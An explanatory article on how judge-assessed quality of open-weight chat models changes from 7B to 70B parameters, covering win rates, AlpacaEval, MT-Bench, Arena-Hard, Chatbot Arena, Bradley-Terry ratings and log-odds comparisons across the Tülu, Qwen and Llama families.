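# How the judged quality of open-weight chat models changes from 7B to 70B parameters, and what win rates can show

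## What is a win rate, and how are chat models judged?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training on large amounts of text. A model's size is usually given as its parameter count, so a 7B model has seven billion parameters and a 70B model has seventy billion. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Developers often release such models in families of several sizes trained in roughly the same way, and the larger models cost more to run. Researchers commonly report how much better the larger models' answers are as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. The judge may be a person or another language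 model.

### Chat models and their usual sizes

A base model, trained only on raw text, continues a passage well but often handles requests badly. Developers usually turn it into a chat model in two further stages. The first is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early example, Alpaca, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 such pairs generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

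The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will favour, then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Both methods push a model towards much the same thing that a win rate measures.

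Meta set the pattern for sizes. It released its first LLaMA models in February 2023 at 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) followed in July with 7B, 13B and 70B, each as a base model and a chat model. Meta also trained a 34B version but held it back because it had not had time to red-team it (to probe it for harmful behaviour). Llama 2 is better for comparing sizes than the first LLaMA because all its models trained on 2 trillion tokens. The two smaller LLaMA models trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, so training data increased along with size. Other developers chose sizes similar to Meta's. The models supported by *LlamaFactory* (2024), a toolkit for fine-tuning, include Baichuan 2 and Vicuna 1.5 at 7B and 13B, Mistral at 7B, and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B.

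Models of different sizes need different hardware. A weight takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and users can compress it to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality.

| Llama 2 size | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Pretraining time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 184,320 |
| 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 368,640 |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,720,320 |

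At 16 bits per parameter, the 7B model fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The 13B model is slightly too large for that card and needs a bigger one, such as the 80 GB Nvidia A100. The 70B model needs two A100s. These figures don't include the extra memory used during a conversation.

Parameter count has since become a less simple measure, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, called the active parameters, to process each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters in total, of which 10 billion are active. Such a model needs as much memory as a large model but does roughly as much computation as a small one.

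### One comparison, from prompt to percentage

Capability benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) need no judge, because a program can check the answers. Many requests to chat models have no single right answer, so a judge has to compare responses.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints one such comparison in full. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, followed by a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. Two models answer: LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. Both answer the multiple-choice question correctly. For the examples, LLaMA-13B lists "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna-13B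 gives a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, receives the whole exchange and writes a short assessment. It finds LLaMA-13B's examples repetitive and unclear and Vicuna-13B's more helpful, relevant and detailed, and it names Vicuna-13B the winner.

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The evaluator repeats the comparison over a set of prompts, always against the same reference model, and averages. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write this as

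win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[f(z_m, z_b, x)],

where x is a prompt, z_m and z_b are the answers of the model m and the reference model b, f is the judge's preference for z_m on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over prompts. Two properties follow. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if m scores 70% against b, then b scores 30% against m.

Model judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers, it reached the same verdict after the positions were swapped in only 65% of cases. Evaluators therefore either randomise the order or run each comparison both ways. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison both ways and declared a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

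The way ties are counted can change a win rate by several points. Suppose a model wins on 50 prompts out of 100, ties on 20 and loses on 30. Counting a tie as half a win gives 60%, dropping the ties gives 50/80, or 62.5%, and counting only outright wins gives 50%. Half credit is the usual convention, though Touvron and colleagues dropped ties when they reported GPT-4's verdicts on Llama 2. According to its documentation, *AlpacaEval*, the most widely known benchmark of this kind, gives half credit when two answers are identical and otherwise requires the judge to choose one.

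### The main instruments

Most of the evidence on how judged quality changes with model size comes from four evaluations. The table gives their original settings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each have two versions.

| Instrument | Prompts | Reference model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | the same 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | none (scores from 1 to 10) | GPT-4 |
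| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | whatever visitors type | none (many opponents) | visitors |

AlpacaEval began as a quick check for developers working on a model. Its instructions resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo, and a full run costs less than ten dollars. Against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons, Vicuna-13B 70.4% and Alpaca-7B 26.5%, which left strong models little room to score higher. Version 2.0 introduced a much stronger reference model and a new judge, and the same Alpaca-7B fell to 2.6%, so a win rate means little unless its reference is named. Version 2.0 also uses the probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigns to each verdict, so a close call may count as 0.55 of a win instead of a whole one, as it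 would have before. The leaderboard now defaults to the length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the result would have been with answers of equal length.

MT-Bench normally produces a score out of ten rather than a win rate. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers, and the model's score is the average. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, and Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of it, scored 6.39. Their MMLU scores were only five points apart, at 47.0 and 52.1. Tuning can evidently raise judged quality a lot while adding little measured knowledge, so any comparison between sizes has to keep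 the tuning the same. Zheng and colleagues also warn that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

The same paper gave the main argument for using a model as a judge. On MT-Bench answers, GPT-4 agreed with expert human raters in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, while random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

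Arena-Hard is meant to separate models that score about the same on easier prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then rated each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The team discarded the prompts that scored low and drew two of the rest from each of 250 topics. The judge writes its own solution first and then picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, for 1,000 judgments per model. Among twenty leading models, 87% of pairs could be separated with confidence using Arena-Hard, compared with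 23% using MT-Bench.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people judge chat models. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The research group LMSYS opened the site in April 2023. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used 4,700 votes to rank nine models, most of them between 6B and 13B. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

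Its fourth button, "Both are bad", lets voters say whether either answer is good enough, while the other three compare the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average, and for a given pair its share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, the period with the most data. Voters' standards rose while their comparisons held steady, which is a good reason to prefer comparisons when the votes span a year or more.

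### What is in use in 2026

All four instruments are still in use, with some parts replaced. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, built one program that runs AlpacaEval, both versions of Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with any judge the user selects, partly because OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and older models. Retiring a reference model does little harm because its answers ship with the benchmark, but a retired judge cannot assess new answers, and results that depend on it cannot be repeated.

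For their own runs, Lushtaku and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. It was the cheapest judge they tested and one of the two that agreed best with human votes. It scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into a preference between 0 and 1. Even when one answer scores 10 and the other 0, the preference is only about 0.95. With this judge, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B scored 78% on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1, whose reference answers date from 2023. It scored 50% on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has harder prompts and newer references. Lushtaku and colleagues caution that these figures can't be compared with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, because the judge and its instructions differ.

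Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, still ranks models by blind human votes. According to its *FAQ*, a vote does not count if the voter knows which models are answering. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes a model's results against one opponent. To put many models on a single scale, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each model a strength, here a for model A and b for model B, and assumes that

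P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. Software then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues present the formula for votes with a winner and note that the method extends to ties. The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings a little after every game, but switched to Bradley-Terry because its estimates are statistically better. It still reports ratings on the Elo scale.

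Solving the formula for the difference in strength gives

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)),

which is the log-odds of a win. On the Elo scale a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Take a win rate of 75%. The odds are 3 to 1, the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and the gap is about 191 points.

| Win rate | Log-odds | Rating gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
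| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 512 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

The same change in win rate corresponds to a larger change in rating when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 55% takes 35 rating points, while going from 90% to 95% takes 130.

A rating gap can also be converted into a win rate. On the first Arena leaderboard, Vicuna-13B scored 1169 and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B scored 858, a gap that predicts a win for Vicuna in 86% of their decisive battles. Gaps at the top are now far narrower. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, in which the three leading models had 1527, 1520 and 1513 points. Each is seven points ahead of the next, which corresponds to a win rate of 51% for the higher-rated model.

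The same arithmetic can estimate how often one model would beat another when each has been compared only with a common reference. Suppose a 7B model wins 10% of its comparisons with the reference and a 70B model from the same family wins 25%. Their odds of winning are 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of three. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the 70B model would win about 75% of direct comparisons with the 7B model, a gap of 191 points, even though their win rates against the reference differ by only 15 percentage points. The estimate depends on a single number capturing each model's strength against every opponent. Judges' preferences do not always fit that assumption, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

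## How much does judged quality rise with size within one model family?

Model judges nearly always rate the larger of two chat models from the same family higher overall. Published win rates imply that a model of about 70B would beat one of about 7B from the same family in 61% to 80% of direct comparisons, depending on the family and the benchmark. Doubling a model's size raises its judged quality more below 7B than above it. Published win rates exaggerate this difference because they can't exceed 100%, which leaves strong models little room to improve, but some of the difference remains after correcting for that limit.

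### One recipe at three sizes

Isolating the effect of size requires models with the same pretraining and tuning. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) came close with Tülu 2, a set of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 base models for two passes over the same 326,154 example requests and answers, with a lower learning rate for the 70B model. They then made a second version of each model with DPO, using UltraFeedback, a public set of answer pairs. They tested all the models on the original AlpacaEval, with text-davinci-003 as the reference model.

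After instruction tuning alone, the win rates were 73.9% at 7B, 78.9% at 13B and 86.6% at 70B. After DPO they were 85.1%, 89.5% and 95.1%. DPO narrowed the gap between the 7B and 70B models from 12.7 to 10.0 percentage points, but widened it from 0.83 to 1.22 in log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 70B model would win about 70% of direct comparisons with the 7B model before DPO and about 77% after it.

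MT-Bench, which has no reference model, supports the log-odds reading. From smallest to largest, the instruction-tuned models scored 6.30, 6.70 and 7.49 out of ten, and the DPO models scored 6.27, 7.00 and 7.89. DPO barely changed the 7B model's score but raised the 70B model's by 0.40, so the gap between them grew from 1.19 to 1.62.

Ivison and colleagues also evaluated Llama 2 models tuned in other ways. One set was trained on an older mixture of examples. Another was trained with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the base model and training only a small set of added weights. They also included Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version.

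| Tuning of Llama 2 | 7B | 13B | 70B | Gap from 7B to 70B (points) | Gap (log-odds) | Predicted win rate, 70B against 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 data, QLoRA | 56.1% | 65.6% | 78.6% | 22.5 | 1.06 | 74% |
| Older data mixture | 64.5% | 67.7% | 82.8% | 18.3 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Tülu 2 | 73.9% | 78.9% | 86.6% | 12.7 | 0.83 | 70% |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | 85.1% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 77% |
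| Llama-2-Chat | 87.3% | 91.4% | 94.5% | 7.2 | 0.92 | 71% |

The gap in points shrinks steadily as the 7B model's win rate rises, and the largest gap is three times the smallest. In log-odds, the largest gap is only about one and a half times the smallest, and the gaps no longer shrink steadily. Most of the variation in points therefore comes from where the win rates fall on the scale. The Llama-2-Chat gap looks small in points for a tenfold increase in size, but it implies that the 70B model would win seven in ten comparisons with the 7B model.

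### Does better tuning help small models more?

Ivison and colleagues compared the older data mixture with the new one at each model size. The new mixture improved the 7B model's average score across eight benchmarks by 13% and the 70B model's by only 1%. They suggest that the quality of tuning data may matter less as models grow.

The averages overstate how much more the new data mixture improved judged quality at 7B than at 70B. About two-thirds of the 7B model's average gain came from a single test of toxic output, where its rate fell from 39.9% to 7.0%. The 70B model could not improve on that test because it already scored 0% with the older data. On AlpacaEval, the new mixture raised the win rate by 9.4 points at 7B, 11.2 at 13B and 3.8 at 70B. In log-odds, the gains are 0.44, 0.58 and 0.29. By that measure, the mixture helped the 7B model about 1.5 times as much as the 70B model, compared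 with about 2.5 times in points, and it helped the 13B model most.

DPO had the opposite pattern, adding 0.70 to the log-odds at 7B, 0.82 at 13B and 1.10 at 70B. In these results, whether tuning makes up for small size depends on the kind of tuning.

In a second experiment, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024, *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*) trained models of two sizes on identical data. GPT-4 Turbo listed the skills needed to answer requests, then wrote requests and answers that each combined a random pair of those skills. Trained on 1,000 of these examples, Llama 2 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Llama 2 13B reached 22.7%. The gap is 0.61 in log-odds, which predicts that the 13B model would win 65% of direct comparisons.

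Tülu 2 used the same two base models, but its gap between 7B and 13B was only 0.28, so the base models alone don't determine the size of the gap. The two experiments differ in their training data, reference models and correction for length, and it isn't possible to say which of these accounts for the difference.

### Newer families

Developers later published results for their own model families, mostly on Arena-Hard v0.1. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers an Alibaba family with unusually many sizes. Its chat models scored 52.0% on Arena-Hard at 7B, 68.3% at 14B, 74.5% at 32B and 81.2% at 72B. Their MT-Bench scores were 8.75, 8.88, 9.20 and 9.35. That is a rise of only 0.60 across a tenfold increase in size, and the largest model was already close to the maximum of ten. The report also gives Arena-Hard results for Llama 3.1 and the earlier Qwen2.

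In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) measured length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and their own Tülu 3 models, which they built on the Llama 3.1 base models. The next table converts both sets of results to log-odds and divides each gap between two model sizes by the number of doublings between them. From 7B to 70B is 3.3 doublings.

| Family and benchmark | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap (log-odds) | Gain per doubling | Predicted win rate, larger against smaller |
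|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, Arena-Hard | 7B: 25.0% | 72B: 48.1% | 1.02 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, Arena-Hard | 8B: 27.8% | 70B: 55.7% | 1.18 | 0.38 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard | 7B: 52.0% | 72B: 81.2% | 1.38 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8B: 24.2% | 70B: 33.4% | 0.45 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Tülu 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8B: 34.5% | 70B: 49.8% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7B: 29.0% | 72B: 47.7% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 69% |

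For comparison, Tülu 2 gained 0.25 per doubling before DPO and 0.37 after it.

The table lists Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on both benchmarks, and the gap between sizes is much larger on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than twice as large for Llama 3.1. One likely reason is that Arena-Hard's prompts are harder, since a small model can answer an easy request well. Arena-Hard also gives extra weight to strong verdicts, which pushes its win rates away from 50%, so the direct win rates predicted from it are probably somewhat high. Only the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

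Qwen3's largest dense model ("dense" means that it uses all its weights for every token) has 32B parameters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each model with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Without thinking, the Arena-Hard win rates were 79.6% at 8B, 86.3% at 14B and 92.8% at 32B. With thinking, they were 85.8%, 91.7% and 93.8%. The gap between 8B and 32B is 1.19 in log-odds without thinking and 0.92 with it. Without thinking, two doublings in parameter count produced about as large a gap in Qwen3 as three doublings did in Llama 3.1.

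The models in this family differ in training as well as size. The 32B model went through four stages of training after pretraining. The models of 14B and below were instead trained by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In an experiment on the 8B model, distillation gave better results in mathematics and coding than reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time. The smaller models may therefore be stronger than they would have been with the 32B model's training, in which case the published gap understates the effect of size.

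Above 32B, the Qwen3 family has a mixture-of-experts model with 235B parameters, 22B of them active, which scored 96.1% without thinking. Such models are hard to rank by a single measure of size. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30B parameters but only 3B active, and it scored 88.0%, much closer to the dense 14B model than to the dense 32B. In the Qwen2 family, a mixture-of-experts model with 57B parameters, 14B of them active, scored 17.8% on Arena-Hard, below the dense 7B model's 25.0%, but it scored higher on MT-Bench, 8.55 to 8.26.

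The most recent series is Qwen3.5, which Lushtaku and colleagues tested in 2026 from 0.8B to 35B-A3B, with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. On most benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, scores rose at every step from 0.8B to 27B, and the sizes' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The exceptions were MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard, a version of Arena-Hard with prompts machine-translated into 23 languages.

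MT-Bench is probably an exception because it is imprecise. It has only 80 questions, and in another of the team's experiments the interval for Qwen3.5-9B was nine points wide on MT-Bench, compared with five on AlpacaEval. On m-Arena-Hard, the problem may be that weak models score too low to tell apart. In Polish, for example, all seven of the other open models the team tested scored 6% or less.

### Does the curve flatten?

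The table shows how Arena-Hard v0.1 win rates change from one model size to the next in Alibaba's two best-documented families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The Qwen3 results are for non-thinking mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* provides the figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 models.

| Family | Step | Win rates | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 3B | 9.0% to 23.7% | 14.7 | 1.14 |
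| Qwen2.5 | 3B to 7B | 23.7% to 52.0% | 28.3 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 14B | 52.0% to 68.3% | 16.3 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B to 32B | 68.3% to 74.5% | 6.2 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B to 72B | 74.5% to 81.2% | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 1.7B | 6.5% to 36.9% | 30.4 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 4B | 36.9% to 66.2% | 29.3 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 | 4B to 8B | 66.2% to 79.6% | 13.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 | 8B to 14B | 79.6% to 86.3% | 6.7 | 0.59 |
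| Qwen3 | 14B to 32B | 86.3% to 92.8% | 6.5 | 0.60 |

In both families, the gain in log-odds per doubling of model size starts above 1 and falls to about 0.7 by 7B to 14B. The percentage scale can't be the cause, because log-odds correct for it. Doubling the size of a very small model raises its judged quality more than doubling the size of a medium-sized one.

Above 8B the two families differ. Qwen3 seems to level off when measured in percentage points, gaining 13.4 from 4B to 8B but only 6.5 from 14B to 32B. In log-odds it gains a steady 0.6 per doubling from 8B to 32B, so the apparent flattening comes from measuring in percentage points. Qwen2.5 slows down in log-odds too. Its gain per doubling drops to about 0.3 above 14B, where its win rates are still between 68% and 81%, and stays near that level up to 72B.

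The gain from one model size to the next in the table is uncertain. Near 93%, a one-point change in win rate changes the log-odds by about 0.15, compared with 0.04 near 50%, so a small sampling error can move the upper Qwen3 figures considerably. Between Qwen3 14B and 32B, the gain per doubling is 0.26 with thinking switched on, compared with 0.60 with it off. Alibaba's measurements of the same model also vary a little. Llama 3.1 8B has an Arena-Hard score of 27.8% in the Qwen2.5 report and 30.1% in the Qwen3 report.

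One pair of models shows how the percentage scale can change the size of a gap. On Arena-Hard v0.1, without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 92.8% and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 88.0%, a gap of 4.8 points. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives results for the same two models on Arena-Hard v2.0, where harder prompts and stronger reference models lowered their scores to 37.4% and 24.8%, a gap of 12.6 points. In log-odds, the gap is nearly the same on both versions, 0.56 on the old one and 0.59 on the new one. The gap in percentage points is wider on v2.0 because percentages compress differences near 100%.

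With thinking on, the agreement is looser, at 0.40 on the old version and 0.57 on the new. Sampling error could explain the difference, and so could mistakes by the judge, which converting to log-odds does not correct. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 5% of comparisons, true win rates of 90% and 95% would be measured as 86% and 90.5%, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.75 to 0.44 in log-odds. The best evidence about flattening therefore comes from models that score near 50%, where neither problem has much effect.

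Tülu 3's length-controlled win rate was 34.5% at 8B, 49.8% at 70B and 51.4% at 405B, so the last increase in size, nearly sixfold, added only 1.6 points. Lambert and colleagues tuned the 405B model with broadly the same recipe as the smaller models but a different set of preference pairs. Its win rate depended heavily on that tuning, rising from 30.4% after instruction tuning to 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The small gain from 70B to 405B could therefore reflect a limit of the recipe as easily as a limit on what size can add.

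Meta's own chat models on the same base continued to improve from 70B to 405B. Llama 3.1 rose from 33.4% to 38.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 55.7% to 69.3% on Arena-Hard. On both benchmarks, doubling the parameters in this range added about 60% as much in log-odds as doubling them between 8B and 70B. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) also gives Arena-Hard scores of 36.1% for Qwen1.5-72B and 39.8% for Qwen1.5-110B, a gain of 0.26 in log-odds per doubling.

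Within the Llama 2 generation, the curve has no consistent shape. Tülu 2's gain per doubling was 0.31 from 7B to 13B and 0.23 from 13B to 70B, which suggests mild flattening. But when Ivison and colleagues applied the same tuning data to Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, the win rates were 58.0% at 7B, 64.1% at 13B and 76.8% at 34B, so the gain per doubling rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Together, the results suggest a curve that is steep up to about 7B and shallower after that, with no clear end to the gains by 70B.

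### Which requests benefit most from size?

An average over many prompts can hide large differences between kinds of prompt. The next table shows MT-Bench scores by category for the Tülu 2 models trained with DPO.

| MT-Bench category | 7B | 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 6.05 | 9.35 | 3.30 |
| Reasoning | 4.30 | 7.00 | 2.70 |
| Mathematics | 2.35 | 4.65 | 2.30 |
| Coding | 3.32 | 4.70 | 1.38 |
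| Roleplay | 7.95 | 9.25 | 1.30 |
| Writing | 8.35 | 9.25 | 0.90 |
| Science | 8.23 | 9.00 | 0.77 |
| Humanities | 9.60 | 9.90 | 0.30 |

Extraction, reasoning, mathematics and coding account for three-quarters of the total gain. Each category score is an average of only 20 grades, so the exact order of the categories is unreliable, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is large. One interpretation is that a 7B model writes nearly as well as a 70B model and falls behind only on tasks where an answer can be wrong.

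*WRAVAL* (2026), a benchmark for writing assistance, also suggests that performance on tasks such as rewriting text in a witty tone may level off at smaller model sizes than performance on reasoning tasks. Its tests concentrated on compressed models of 0.5B to 4B, and a model graded the results from 0 to 100.

Both results, however, use absolute grades, which have a maximum of 10. The 7B Tülu 2 model scored 9.60 in the humanities, so the 70B model could have gained at most 0.40, no matter how much better its answers were. Pairwise comparisons against a strong reference model avoid this limit.

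In the Arena-Hard v2.0 results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, size helped Qwen3 more on creative writing than on hard prompts, which are mostly about software engineering and mathematics. From 4B to 32B, its score rose from 18.4% to 63.6% on creative writing and from 14.8% to 37.7% on hard prompts. That is a gain per doubling of 0.68 in log-odds on creative writing and 0.42 on hard prompts. The two sets of prompts use different reference models, but this should affect the level of the scores more than the gap between sizes.

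Qwen3's results on Creative Writing v3, another benchmark with a model as judge, also show no early plateau. With thinking mode off, the scores were 53.6 at 4B, 64.5 at 8B, 73.1 at 14B and 78.3 at 32B. Quality on short rewriting tasks may well level off at a few billion parameters, as *WRAVAL* suggests, but on longer creative work model judges still prefer larger models up to 32B.

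## Do human raters see the same gap between sizes?

People also prefer the larger of two chat models from the same family, but by a smaller margin than model judges do. Votes on Chatbot Arena imply that Llama 2-Chat 70B would score about 60% against the 7B version, compared with the 71% implied by GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. Much of the difference probably comes from ties, which are common on Arena and rare on AlpacaEval.

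### Meta's human study of Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues asked people to compare Llama 2-Chat with other developers' chat models on about 4,000 prompts. Roughly half were single requests: factual questions, writing tasks, language help, recommendations and casual dialogue. The rest were longer conversations that annotators had with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or a mixture of the two. Three raters saw each pair of answers in random order and judged which was better ("helpful while also being safe and honest") on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

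The 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo), tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate was 51.8% counting each tie as half a win and 52.6% excluding ties, so the two models were nearly even. The 7B model beat MPT-7B-Chat, a model of the same size from MosaicML, on 60% of prompts. The unreleased 34B model won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna-33B and with Falcon-40B.

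These figures don't measure the gap between sizes, because the raters never compared two sizes of Llama 2-Chat with each other and each size faced different opponents. The 34B model has a higher win rate than the 70B model because it faced weaker opponents.

The raters often disagreed. Touvron and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 to measure agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lower when the models were closely matched, as with the 70B model and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better, as with the 34B model and Falcon-40B.

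Touvron and colleagues also warned that 4,000 prompts can't cover everything people ask, that raters judged only the last answer in each conversation, and that other prompts or instructions could give other results. They say the set has no coding or reasoning prompts, although one of their printed examples is a problem about how many jelly beans are left after removing 35% of 60. Reasoning and coding were among the tasks where Tülu 2 gained most from size, so a prompt set without them would probably understate what a larger model adds.

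A second run showed how much win rates can depend on the set-up. In the main study, ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat received the same system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, safe, unbiased and positive. When the team removed that instruction from ChatGPT only, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and from 36% to nearly 49% on single requests.

Arena's visitors judged Llama 2-Chat less favourably. A copy of the site's ratings from 5 September 2023, *leaderboard table 20230905* (2023), lists the 70B model at 1060 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1118, which predicts a score of 42% for Llama 2-Chat against it. Visitors could ask for code or mathematics and were not told to weigh safety, so some difference from Meta's result is unsurprising.

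### Arena ratings from 7B to 70B

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, October 2023) lists Arena ratings of 985 for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 1012 for the 13B version. This 27-point gap predicts a score of 54% for the larger model. Vicuna was rated 997 at 7B and 1041 at 13B, a 44-point gap, which predicts 56%.

Jiang and colleagues did not list the 70B model, but the September table and a later copy, *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), include it. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) gives ratings for mid-2024, fitted to a much larger set of Arena votes.

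| Family and date | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap (points) | Expected score, larger against smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, September 2023 | 7B: 979 | 70B: 1060 | 81 | 61% |
| Llama 2-Chat, November 2023 | 7B: 1008 | 70B: 1072 | 64 | 59% |
| Llama 2-Chat, mid-2024 | 7B: 1036 | 70B: 1108 | 72 | 60% |
| Qwen1.5, mid-2024 | 7B: 1079 | 72B: 1151 | 72 | 60% |
| Llama 3, mid-2024 | 8B: 1154 | 70B: 1202 | 48 | 57% |
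| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | 9B: 1180 | 27B: 1210 | 30 | 54% |

The mid-2024 figures for Llama 2-Chat come from a method Dekoninck and colleagues designed to combine evidence from different kinds of prompt. The other mid-2024 figures come from a standard Bradley-Terry fit.

Only gaps within one table are meaningful. Llama 2-Chat 7B gained 29 points between September and November 2023 although its weights had not changed. The site still used the Elo system then, which gives recent votes more influence. Chiang and colleagues found that this system made the ratings vary considerably.

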